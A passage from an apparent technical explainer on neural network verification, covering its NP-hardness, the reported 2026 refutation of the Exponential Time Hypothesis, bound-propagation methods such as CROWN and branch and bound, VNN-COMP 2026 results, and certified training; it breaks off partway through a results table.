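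A verifier that was both complete and fast on all ReLU networks would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. That would prove P = NP, which most researchers think is false but nobody has disproved. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* cites a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that approximation is hard too. Finding the largest perturbation radius at which a network is still robust is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if the answer only has to be within a constant factor of the true radius.

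NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. Training doesn't arrange neurons into clauses that contradict each other in subtle ways. Reluplex, for instance, had to check only a tiny fraction of the possible cases for the ACAS Xu networks. NP-completeness doesn't predict whether a particular network will be easy to verify, nor does it imply that large networks are the hard ones.

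The guide also says that every complete verifier "must take exponential time in the worst case". NP-completeness doesn't show that. Even if P and NP are different, the best algorithm could be slower than every polynomial and still much faster than exponential. Ruling that out required a stronger assumption, which failed in October 2026.

### How verifiers did in 2026

Half of the formulas in SAT ReLU are satisfiable and half are not. The time limits for the 100 instances add up to 2.8 hours, or about 100 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

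| Tool | Proofs for the 50 unsatisfiable formulas | Counterexamples for the 50 satisfiable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 | 50 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 |

For several tools, finding a solution was much easier than proving that none exists. SobolBox has a mode for binary inputs that tries points made of zeros and ones and never attempts a proof. NNV, n2v and ACT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only one proof between them.

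SuperSimple's 31 proofs look odd for a tool that never splits. In the construction above, y₁ reaches 1 when all inputs are ½, and y₂ reaches 0 at every combination of zeros and ones. Correct limits on each output separately therefore can't exclude a counterexample, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Rounding may have pushed a limit just below 1. That would also fit with the 14 penalties the tool received on this benchmark for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples.

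NNV proved nothing and Bright proved everything on the same networks with the same time limits, so the difference comes from the tools and their settings, not from NP-completeness. Bright's developers describe it as still under development, and it handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of choices fails, the program records the reason as a new clause and never tries that combination again.

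The four perfect scores are also weak evidence about the worst case. The formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, and dedicated SAT solvers normally solve random 3-SAT formulas of that size in a fraction of a second. A benchmark to test the limits of verifiers as well as their correctness would need larger formulas or ones chosen to be hard.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

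The stronger assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than 0. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. By August 2026 the best known algorithm for general 3-SAT needed about 1.307ⁿ, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). For 100 variables that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰, but the growth is still exponential. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms may lower the base further, but they cannot bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

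On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The blog *Computational Complexity* called it that week's big news (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). The algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to Scott Aaronson (2026). Since √log n grows without limit, the running time eventually falls below cⁿ for every fixed c above 1. But √log n grows very slowly and is still below 4 for a million variables (using natural logarithms).

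Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later. It presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm uses no randomness, and it both decides whether a formula has solutions and counts them. Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

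This doesn't change the NP-completeness of verification, which is proved by translating between problems and doesn't depend on how long 3-SAT takes to solve. P versus NP also remains open, because exp(n/√log n) still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

One lower bound for verification, derived from the encoding, did depend on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were true, a known lemma would guarantee hard formulas in which the number of clauses is at most proportional to the number of variables. Their networks, with c + 2v neurons, would also grow only in proportion to v. Every complete verifier would then need time exponential in the number of neurons, as the guide says. That argument has now lost its premise, as has every other lower bound that assumes the hypothesis, as Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). General ReLU verification might still take exponential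 time in the worst case, but this argument no longer shows it.

It doesn't follow that verification has become faster, even in theory. The encoding turns formulas into networks, and a verifier would need the reverse translation. NP-completeness guarantees that one exists, but the formula may have far more variables than the network has neurons. For example, suppose an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and 13,305 weights calculates with 32-bit whole numbers. Spelling out one multiplication bit by bit takes up to about a thousand small steps, each with its own variables, so a direct translation has on the order of ten million variables. An algorithm that takes exp(n/√log n) steps would take far longer on that formula than trying all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns of the neurons.

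OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help with the SAT ReLU formulas either, even though they need no translation. Szeider, of TU Wien, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix still searches exhaustively whenever the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store a formula on which the algorithm would save time.

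## Image classifiers and the verification competition

Random formulas are a poor guide to how hard trained networks are to verify. Most research on verifying trained networks concerns image classifiers. The usual specification is local robustness, which requires the correct class to keep the highest score as long as no pixel value in an image x₀ changes by more than the perturbation radius ε.

An image classifier keeps choosing the right class, c, as long as its score for c minus its score for j stays positive for every other class j. Each difference is a linear function of the outputs, so a verifier can add it to the network as an extra layer and look for its lowest value. A network with ten classes needs nine such differences, and one with 200 classes needs 199.

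A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the network 3,072 inputs. Splitting the input ranges, as is done for ACAS Xu, is impractical with so many. The leading verifiers instead compute limits for the whole region at once and split on neurons only where those limits are too loose.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic finds limits on neuron values with the least computation. Suppose a verifier has a lower and an upper limit for each input of a layer. To find the upper limit of a neuron's weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the opposite. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier can apply it to both limits and move on to the next layer.

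For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x from −1 to 2, this again gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the limit of 1.25.

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. The first neuron reaches 2 only at x = 2, where the second outputs 1, not 0. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example: if x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the limits soon become useless in a deep network.

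### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each value depends on the input. Take an unstable neuron whose weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Plotted against z, ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. Between l and u, it stays below the straight line that joins its two end points, and above any line through zero with a slope λ between 0 and 1:

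λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the first neuron of the example, l = −1 and u = 2, so ReLU(x) is at most 2(x + 1)/3. For the second, ReLU(x − 1) is at least λ(x − 1). The output adds the first neuron and subtracts the second, so an upper bound needs the upper line for the first and the lower line for the second:

f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − λ(x − 1)

CROWN fixes λ in advance. A common rule sets λ to 0 if the range of z extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 otherwise. The second neuron's range is −2 to 1, so λ is 0. The bound is then 2(x + 1)/3, which reaches 2 at x = 2, so CROWN does no better than intervals on this example.

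In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. Then it writes each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a single linear function of the image. Its maximum over the region is easy to find, because each input can be set to its upper or lower limit independently. Before this, CROWN has to run the same procedure for the neurons in the earlier layers, because it needs their l and u to draw the lines.

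CROWN can give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it lets terms cancel across neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and a third adds their outputs. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. CROWN finds this range, while interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4.

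PyRAT and CORA use a related representation called a zonotope, in which every value is a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The usual zonotope for ReLU bounds the function between two parallel lines. In the example, this gives the second neuron's lower line a slope of ⅓, and the bound on f(x) becomes 5/3.

### Choosing better slopes

Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. The bound above is linear in x and therefore has its maximum at one end of the range. At x = −1 it equals 2λ, and at x = 2 it equals 2 − λ:

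| Slope λ | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 2 | Upper bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ⅓ | ⅔ | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| ⅔ | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best slope is ⅔, where the two ends balance. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient steps, the same kind of small, repeated adjustments used to train a network. It starts with a slope for each unstable neuron, calculates how a small change in each would affect the final bound, and adjusts them all to tighten it. If it stops early, the bound is looser but still correct.

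The result for the example, 4/3, is much closer to the true maximum of 1. It is still above 1.25, so α-CROWN cannot prove the specification by itself.

### Why no choice of lines is enough

More optimisation would not help, because 4/3 is the best bound available to any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region (one without dents). At x = 1, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. But the straight segment between the points on the first neuron's graph at x = −1 and x = 2 has a height of 4/3 at x = 1. Any convex region that contains the graph also contains this segment, so these methods can't rule out outputs of 4/3 and 0, and therefore can't prove a bound below 4/3.

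Hadi Salman and colleagues described the general form of this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). It applies to intervals, zonotopes and CROWN when they treat neurons one at a time, and faster computers don't remove it.

One way past it is to add constraints that involve several neurons. In the example, the first output minus the second is never more than 1, and adding that constraint would exclude the false point. In a large network, however, finding useful constraints is itself hard. α,β-CROWN derives some of them, called cutting planes, from the cases it has already worked through. The other way is to split the problem into more cases.

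### Branch and bound

Suppose the verifier splits the example's second neuron into its off and on states, which is the same as splitting the range at x = 1.

If the second neuron is off, x is at most 1 and f(x) = ReLU(x). The first neuron's weighted sum now lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line, (x + 1)/2, is at most 1. If the second neuron is on, x is at least 1, so the first neuron must also be on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The upper bound is 1 in both cases, which proves the specification.

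The verifier has to recompute the first neuron's limits after the split. With the old line, 2(x + 1)/3, both parts would still give 4/3 at x = 1.

In branch and bound, the verifier takes a part of the problem in which the bound is too weak, splits it on an unstable neuron and bounds the two new parts. It discards every part in which the bound proves the specification, and repeats this until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. Reluplex also splits on neurons, but a verifier with good bounds can often discard a part after a few splits.

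In the example, the condition "x is at most 1" simply shortens the input range. In an image classifier, the condition that a neuron is off cuts through thousands of input dimensions at a slant, and separate limits on each input can't describe the resulting shape. Older methods solved a linear optimisation problem for each part. β-CROWN avoids that with a multiplier. In the off part of the example, 1 − x is never negative, so adding β(1 − x) to an upper bound keeps it valid there for any β of 0 or more. With β = ½, the bound becomes

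(x + 1)/2 + ½(1 − x) = 1

for every x. The verifier can now take the maximum over the whole original region, as before the split, and still get 1. It adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps along with the slopes. All of this consists of multiplying tables of numbers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of parts at once. α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021.

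### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers ran all thirteen tools on rented Amazon machines. Each team could choose from three machine types that cost about the same. Ten teams chose a machine with 32 processor cores and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three chose one with 64 cores and no GPU. Networks came in the ONNX format and specifications in VNN-LIB, and every team had to supply scripts that installed and ran its tool automatically.

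Whoever proposed a benchmark also set the time limit for each of its instances. The rules capped the total time at six hours per benchmark, though two benchmarks exceeded that. The organisers measured each tool's startup time and adjusted the limits accordingly. Tools earned no extra points for speed.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proved the specification or found a counterexample. It lost 150 points for a wrong verdict and scored zero for "unknown", a crash or a timeout. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. Without a valid counterexample, a verdict of "holds" counted as correct.

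The 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, which had 3,373 instances. The remaining six formed the extended track, which had 245 instances.

The proposers filtered many of the instances. For CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), they drew test images at random and removed those that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. For the vision transformers, they removed both the images that were easy to verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

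### Results

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list Vibecheck, a new tool whose code an AI model wrote, close behind with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637, and no other tool reached 2,100. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, solved 1,551.

Almost all of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left open come from nine benchmarks with images as inputs:

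| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Yolo (object detection) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
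| MetaRoom (indoor cameras) | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On these nine, α,β-CROWN solved 869 of 1,075 instances, or 81%. On the other fifteen, it solved all but 3 of 2,298.

SuperSimple's results show how much verifying image classifiers depends on splitting. It found 33 counterexamples for CIFAR-100 and 35 for TinyImageNet, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved nothing on either. This is partly because the filter removed the images that CROWN can handle. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which makes bounding networks of this size slow. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so hardly any of those needed splitting.

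α,β-CROWN did not have the highest score on the vision transformers. ACT returned "holds" for all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it. The proposers had already removed the images with counterexamples that were easy to find, so if some of ACT's verdicts were wrong, the other tools would have had little chance of exposing them.

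### Comparison with 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in those benchmarks, or 95.4%.

Eight benchmarks joined the regular track in 2026, among them the vision transformers and the networks in Challenging Certified Training, so the drop to 93.8% does not mean that the tool got worse. On the 16 benchmarks that both rounds had in common, some of them updated, α,β-CROWN solved 2,615 of 2,709 instances, or 96.5%.

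Most of this improvement comes from CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 129 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026. However, the two rounds used different random draws of images, and the second draw may have been easier. NeuralSAT allows a rough check because both reports list the same version of its code, yet it solved 112 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 137 in 2026. Unless one of the reports lists an outdated version, much of α,β-CROWN's gain on this benchmark could also be due to an easier draw. The organisers would like future rounds to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

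### What a solve rate measures

A solve rate of 94% refers to the share of instances solved, not the share of neural networks that verifiers can handle. For an image classifier, an instance is usually one image. An instance also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, and counterexamples made up more than a third of α,β-CROWN's results.

The solve rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks. One benchmark of small text classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that benchmark, its solve rate would be 90.9%.

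The choice of instances strongly affects what share of them a verifier solves, most clearly in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 cases. Kaulen then picked ten images per network for the competition, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 37% of these 60 instances unsolved. The networks and the tool were the same, but the competition also had shorter time limits.

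The competition's networks are also not representative of those in everyday use. The participants propose most of the benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team contributed seven of the 24. Proposers often simplify a network until current tools can process it. For example, the Yolo benchmark replaces most of the original object detector with a much smaller network. The two vision transformers classify only 60% and 62% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the same images right.

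Tool developers also know most of the benchmarks beforehand and can adjust their settings to them. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, took the position of a user who runs each tool as it comes. He collected 79 classifiers from earlier verification research, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network, he checked 100 images with a radius of 0.012, about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and allowed an hour per image. The tools date from around 2022. α,β-CROWN solved these shares:

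| Type of network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,247 of 2,500 (90%) | 1,828 of 2,500 (73%) |
| ReLU with max pooling | 128 of 400 (32%) | 0 of 100 |
| Tanh | 319 of 600 (53%) | 497 of 600 (83%) |
| Sigmoid | 306 of 600 (51%) | 538 of 600 (90%) |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, and tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped functions. A single program solved from 0% to 90% of the instances, depending on the type of network and the dataset.

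The ranking changed too. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU, the tool BaDNB solved 2,332 instances, including 250 that neither of the other two GPU tools could solve. On the corresponding MNIST networks, it solved only 1,188, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. König concludes that the best tools complement each other, which a single overall score does not show.

Newer versions of the verifiers would probably do better, and some of the failures occurred because the verifiers lacked features, not because the problems were hard. König's sample also isn't representative of real networks, since researchers had chosen or built every network in it to test verifiers. Nobody has taken a random sample of networks in commercial use and measured how many specifications a verifier can prove or disprove for them.

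### Are only small networks verifiable?

A common summary of the field is that formal verification works only for "small topologies", meaning networks with few neurons and layers. The competition results don't fit that description well:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the specification covers | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Whole types of aircraft encounter | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
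| Two-level lattice | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | All inputs from −2 to 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to every colour value | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of 1/255 to every colour value | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

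The number of parameters, or weights, does not alone determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have the second-fewest parameters of any group in the table but the lowest solve rate, while VGG16, the largest network, has a solve rate of 100%.

The two-level lattice networks are large but have only two inputs. Each consists of many simple linear functions and a set of rules for choosing between them. To fit them into the standard layered form, their proposer stacked the separate calculations, so most entries in the weight matrices are zero. With two inputs, a verifier can also cut the input square into small pieces, as with ACAS Xu. Four other tools also solved all 32 instances.

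The competition used the full-size version of VGG16, a well-known image classifier from 2014. The specifications vary greatly in how much of the image may change. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a window of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing a single pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others have fixed values and need no approximation. The affected area starts small and grows from layer to layer. The benchmark also includes changes to all pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved those instances too. However, the benchmark covers only 18 specifications for one network, at up to 20 minutes each on average.

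The number of unstable neurons affects how hard a network is to verify more directly than the parameter count does. Linear bounds represent a stable neuron exactly, and branch and bound never needs to split on it. Relusplitter turns stable neurons into unstable ones, which makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

A wider input region also makes more neurons unstable, as with the ACAS Xu networks, and widens the gap between the upper and lower lines. Without the perturbation radius, a parameter count is therefore a poor guide to verification difficulty.

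The type of layer also matters. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, and then apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into shares. A verifier can treat a stable ReLU neuron exactly, but a product of two varying quantities is curved everywhere, so it has no equivalent case. The proposers had already cut the models down to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is linear after training. Language models use the same kind of layer on a far larger scale.

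The rows of the table differ in time limits, filters and training, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are about 40 times larger than the transformers and have a higher solve rate, but their developers used CROWN during training, which makes a network easier to verify. The table shows that verification is not limited to small networks, but it doesn't show how much size, training, time limits and filters each affect the solve rate.

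### The memory of one GPU

The usual programs keep all their tables in the memory of a single GPU, which in practice limits the size of network they can verify. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about a billion weights, which take up 4 gigabytes. CROWN needs more tables of a similar size for its linear functions.

In June 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapted two methods for training large models to this problem and tested both on two GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and processes half of every table. For the layer above, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. Exact limits for the neurons in the middle of the network would have required constant communication between the GPUs, so the program used intervals there. The resulting bounds were practically unchanged in a two-layer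 network but were off by more than 700 in a network of six layers with 256 neurons each.

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights between the two GPUs. For each layer, both GPUs assemble the complete weight table, use it and then delete it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%.

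Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the weights are rarely the memory bottleneck. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for every combination of neuron, specification and part being processed at the same time. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the GPU processed 4,096 parts at once. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no memory in that test and added 4 megabytes of overhead. For the larger CIFAR-100 classifier, the weights take up 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes. Processing fewer parts at a time saves memory but makes the proof take longer. Dividing the slopes between GPUs would address the bottleneck, but the paper leaves that for future work.

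## Networks trained to be easy to verify

Whether a network meets a specification depends only on the function it computes, but the way it was trained can greatly affect how long verification takes. The CIFAR-100 classifiers, which were trained with CROWN, are a likely example.

### One function, two networks

For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x from −1 to 2, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2 and the best linear bound was 4/3. Neither proves that f(x) is at most 1.25, so the verifier had to split. Here is another network with two ReLU neurons, one behind the other:

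f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

It computes the same function. If x is below 0, the inner ReLU is 0 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. Between 0 and 1, the output is 1 − (1 − x) = x. Above 1, the outer ReLU is 0 and the output is 1.

Interval arithmetic now proves the claim without splitting. The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so subtracting it from 1 gives a value between −1 and 1. The outer ReLU then lies between 0 and 1, and so does f(x). Both neurons are still unstable, so counting unstable neurons would not show the difference.

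Relusplitter makes the opposite change and turns an easy network into a hard one. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, explain the method with a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ is between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The weighted sum is between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on and a verifier can treat it exactly. Relusplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

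a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

c = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If t stands for x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, then a − b = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for every t, so c = ReLU(t + 4.5) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), as before. But t ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, which makes both a and b unstable. This raises the number of unstable neurons in the example network from two to four, and the number of on/off patterns from 4 to 16. Many of these patterns are impossible because a is on exactly when b is off, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately can fail to rule them out. Its linear bounds, which were exact for the original neuron, now have a gap between them.

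Li and Nguyen found that the rewriting made verification more than five times slower on average for a set of fully connected digit classifiers. For convolutional and residual networks, some problems that had taken less than two minutes were still unsolved 20 minutes into verification after the rewriting.

The competition's version mixes original and rewritten networks and allows three times as much time for the rewritten ones. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, and PyRAT solved 94.

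### Bounds in the loss

Certified training tries to produce networks that are easy to verify. During training, it computes guaranteed bounds for each training image and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

The number that training tries to reduce is called the loss. For a classifier, it usually depends on the margins, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class. If mⱼ is the margin over class j, the usual loss is

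L = log(1 + the sum of exp(−mⱼ) over all wrong classes j),

which is small when every margin is large. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, distinguish three losses that differ in where the margins come from. For a made-up image with a single wrong class, they might look like this:

| Loss | Margin it uses | Example margin | Loss value |
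|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At the image itself | 2 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | At the worst input an attack finds within the radius | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Verified | Guaranteed lower limit for the whole region | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss is between the adversarial loss and the verified loss, because an attack can miss the worst input and interval arithmetic can overestimate the loss. If training raises the guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's margin over every other class above zero for an image, the network is provably robust at that image.

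Lowering the verified loss also tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons. In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight. Training can narrow the range by shrinking weights or by relying on inputs that vary less, and a narrower range is less likely to include zero.

With an untrained network and a large radius, however, the limits are so loose that training becomes unstable. Sven Gowal and colleagues, who introduced training with interval bounds, therefore increased the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. They also started with the ordinary loss and shifted towards the verified one:

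κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_verified, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

MTL-IBP, a newer method, mixes the verified loss with the adversarial one instead:

α · L_verified + (1 − α) · L_adversarial

With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.1 × 1.31 + 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.55. Setting α to 0 gives plain adversarial training, which makes a network resist attacks but provides no guarantees. A larger α puts more weight on provable robustness but usually lowers accuracy.

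SABR, another current method, computes interval bounds only for a small box around an input found by an attack. The resulting loss is not a valid bound for the whole region, but this doesn't make the final verdict unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Every kind of certified training needs this check afterward, since bounds for the training images don't apply to other images.

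The best current methods all use interval arithmetic, although its bounds are looser than CROWN's. Kaulen and colleagues call this surprising.

### The price in accuracy

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train all six networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN could prove robustness within 1,000 seconds:

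| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

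In the table, "standard" refers to the width of the network, and none of the networks was trained conventionally. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of images right, so the networks trained for a radius of 2/255 make at least three times as many mistakes. Those trained for 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of the images.

Of the two CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, the wide one has lower certified accuracy than the standard one because more of its checks timed out. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so timeouts should occur only on correctly classified images. Subtracting the proofs and timeouts from the accuracy therefore gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample. This share is 10.9% for the standard network and 10.8% for the wide one. The share of images on which the network is truly robust is between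 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

The networks trained for a radius of 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, even though larger regions are normally harder to verify. Training for a large radius probably forces a network into a form that simple bounds can handle, which would also help explain these networks' low accuracy.

Even with certified training, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, and those timeouts took almost 35 days of computing time. On the 60 instances selected for the competition, SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed no proofs. A network trained with interval bounds may still need more than simple bounds to verify it.

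Because there is a trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should not judge a training method by a single network. They searched automatically for settings where neither measure could improve without worsening the other, and compared the resulting curves. They found that many published results came from poorly chosen settings. SABR generally did better where accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did better where the aim was stronger guarantees. Once they had tuned the older methods as well, recent progress looked smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger perturbation radii.

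### One architecture, different training

The competition's CORA benchmark keeps the architecture fixed, as a fair test of how training affects verification should. Its nine networks all have seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons and cover three datasets and three training methods: ordinary training, training with interval bounds, and training with zonotopes.

The best tools solved 84.4% of the benchmark's instances, mostly by finding counterexamples. They completed only 25 proofs, compared with 21 for SuperSimple, so splitting added little within the time limit, which averaged 30 seconds. These totals combine the three training methods, so they don't show how much certified training helped.

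In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reward a network for keeping its neurons in the same on or off state when the input changes slightly. For each training image, the program searches within the radius for an input that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to make the neurons' weighted sums for the two inputs more alike. It measures this likeness by cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A count of the neurons that switch would not work because it changes in jumps, which gives training no gradual direction to follow.

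This method needs no interval bounds during training, but its search can miss an input that switches a neuron, so a verifier still has to prove after training that the neuron is stable.

Liu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights in four ways and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. At a radius of 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range, they obtained these results:

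| Training method | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Stable neurons | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (adversarial) | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| TRADES (adversarial) | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
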